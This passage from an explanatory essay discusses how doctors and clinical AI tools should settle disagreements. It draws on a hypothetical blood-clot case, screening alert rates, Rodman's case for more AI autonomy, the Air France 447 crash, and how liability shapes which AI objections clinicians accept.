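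In one hypothetical case, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and worried about bleeding. After considering the AI's advice, the doctor might choose a short course of treatment, which neither had suggested at first. The doctor and the AI would then share influence over the decision, since a different initial plan or different advice could have led to a different treatment. An AI that critiqued the doctor's plan could have had the same effect by pointing out the danger of leaving the clot untreated.

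Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement. That is probably right, but it gives a busy clinician little guidance, and they criticize the overruling position for the same vagueness. They also argue that claims about AI's superior accuracy are often inflated. Results like Microsoft's make this harder to argue for diagnosis, but the example Pozzi and colleagues use is about treatment, where patients can reasonably want different things.

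Asking another physician is practical only when disagreements are rare. In the German screening study, radiologists rejected one alert for every 226 women, so getting a second opinion on each would have added little work. In Nairobi, more than a third of visits had an initial red alert, and getting a second opinion on even a fraction of them would soon have created a long queue.

Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Harvard-affiliated centre, would give the AI more control. In a 2025 talk reported by Penn LDI, a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, he argued that AI should carry out the tasks it does well while people supervise from a distance, partly because people who overrule algorithms often get worse results.

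The institute's report illustrates this with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which it says happened after the pilots overruled the autopilot. Rogelberg uses the same crash as an example of over-reliance, writing that the autopilot had already disconnected and the pilots followed faulty directions from another automated system. The crash is therefore poor evidence for giving either people or machines the final say.

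Rodman considers liability the biggest obstacle to this change, because it now falls entirely on the individual clinician. Liability may also make doctors less free to ignore a critic. If a doctor rejects an objection and the patient comes to harm, the record will include the warning. A doctor who accepts a false objection is less likely to have to explain that decision. Doctors may therefore accept objections they don't believe, especially if their managers count unresolved alerts, as Penda's did. A hospital that wants doctors to use their own judgement would have to review the objections they accept as well as the ones they reject.
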